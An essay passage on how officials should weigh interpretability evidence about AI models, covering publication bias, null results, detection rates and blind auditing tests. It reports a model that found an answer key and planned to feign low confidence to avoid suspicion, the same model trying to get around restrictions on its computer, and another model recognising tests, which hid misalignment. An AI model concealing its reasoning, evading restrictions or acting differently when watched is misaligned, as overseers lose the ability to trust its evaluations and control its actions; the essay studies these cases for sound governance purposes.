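An official deciding whether a company may release a model usually can't personally test claims about how interpretable it is. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, warns that governance experts have a limited view of how well anyone understands AI because researchers seldom publish negative results. An official who has read mostly successful papers may therefore trust a developer's analysis too much.

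Selection affects warnings and reassurances differently, because a single example can be enough to support a warning. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* discusses, describes the model finding an answer key by accident. A tool that translates activations into English indicated that the model planned to state low confidence in its answer so as not to look suspicious. Such tools can produce false translations, so the finding needed checking, and the model did give the right answer with low confidence. The episode would be worrying even if Anthropic had searched a thousand transcripts to find it.

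A reassurance such as "We looked and found nothing" is a null result. Like a failed search for a circuit, its value depends on how often the method finds what is there. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and the method never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the method detects such goals 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if it detects them 25% of the time.

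The official should therefore ask for a detection rate from blind tests, in which one team hides a problem in a model and another looks for it. Researchers have run such tests, but they can be too easy. In one that Nanda's team describes, the investigators had access to training data with some obviously suspicious documents, so a good text search could partly replace analysing the model. The official should also ask which methods the developer tried and what each one found, because a safety report has the same selection problem if the developer tried ten methods and reported only the most reassuring result.

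A readable label is not enough to justify a safety measure either. When Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions on the computer it was using, SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Anthropic blocked these features and found that the model became more aggressive, apparently because it used those concepts to hold itself back. Someone going by the labels alone might have expected blocking the features to make the model safer.

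Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. They had already begun to fail by late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction might also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, so the true rate may not be 8%, but the result was a good reason not to rely on the 0% score.
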